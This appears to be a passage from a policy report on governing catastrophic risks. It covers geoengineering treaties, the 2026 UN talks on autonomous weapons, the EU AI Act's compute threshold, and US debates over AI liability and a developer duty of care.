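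A 1977 treaty bans hostile use of techniques that alter the environment, which would cover geoengineering used as a weapon. In 2010 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention asked governments to refrain from geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, except for small studies, until there was enough science to justify it. That request is not binding, and the United States never joined the convention. These measures aim to prevent a programme from starting or from becoming a weapon. If a country went ahead anyway, no treaty would require it to take the precautions that matter most for termination shock, which are maintaining spare aircraft, using separate software at different bases and winding the programme down over decades.

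The latest talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument. They postponed deciding whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had wanted negotiations on binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to such negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

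Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any one country can block them. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it less favourably. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Meyer's view seems more accurate, since Ukraine's drone production has multiplied within a year.

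The same convention set one encouraging precedent in 1995, when its members banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them widely. That ban was easier because few generals thought they needed such lasers, whereas nearly every general now wants drones. The 98 states could also write a treaty without the great powers, as other governments did for landmines in 1997. Such a treaty might make autonomous weapons less respectable, but it would not bind the countries most able to build billions of them. Several European states left the landmine treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine, so even states that join willingly may later leave.

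AI law has moved faster, though not always toward stricter rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a possible systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. White and Baum call for this kind of precaution, which applies before any harm occurs. But the Act exempts military systems, and Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in early 2025. That same year, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

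The US government has leaned towards relying on liability law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks consider existing liability laws more effective than new rules. Legal experts doubt that those laws are strong enough even for harms with clear victims, because few precedents settle whether the developer or the user should pay. Liability could still be a reasonable way to deal with hacked companies and false police reports, but it is a poor main defence against a catastrophe because a bankrupt defendant cannot pay for the damage.

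In September 2026 US senators were discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers, and the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

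The effect of a duty of care would depend largely on what counts as reasonable. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat's owners at fault for lacking a working radio, although most tugboats had none, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By that standard, an AI company could not defend itself by saying its rivals were equally careless. Under a duty of care, an official could apply the same standard before any harm occurred.
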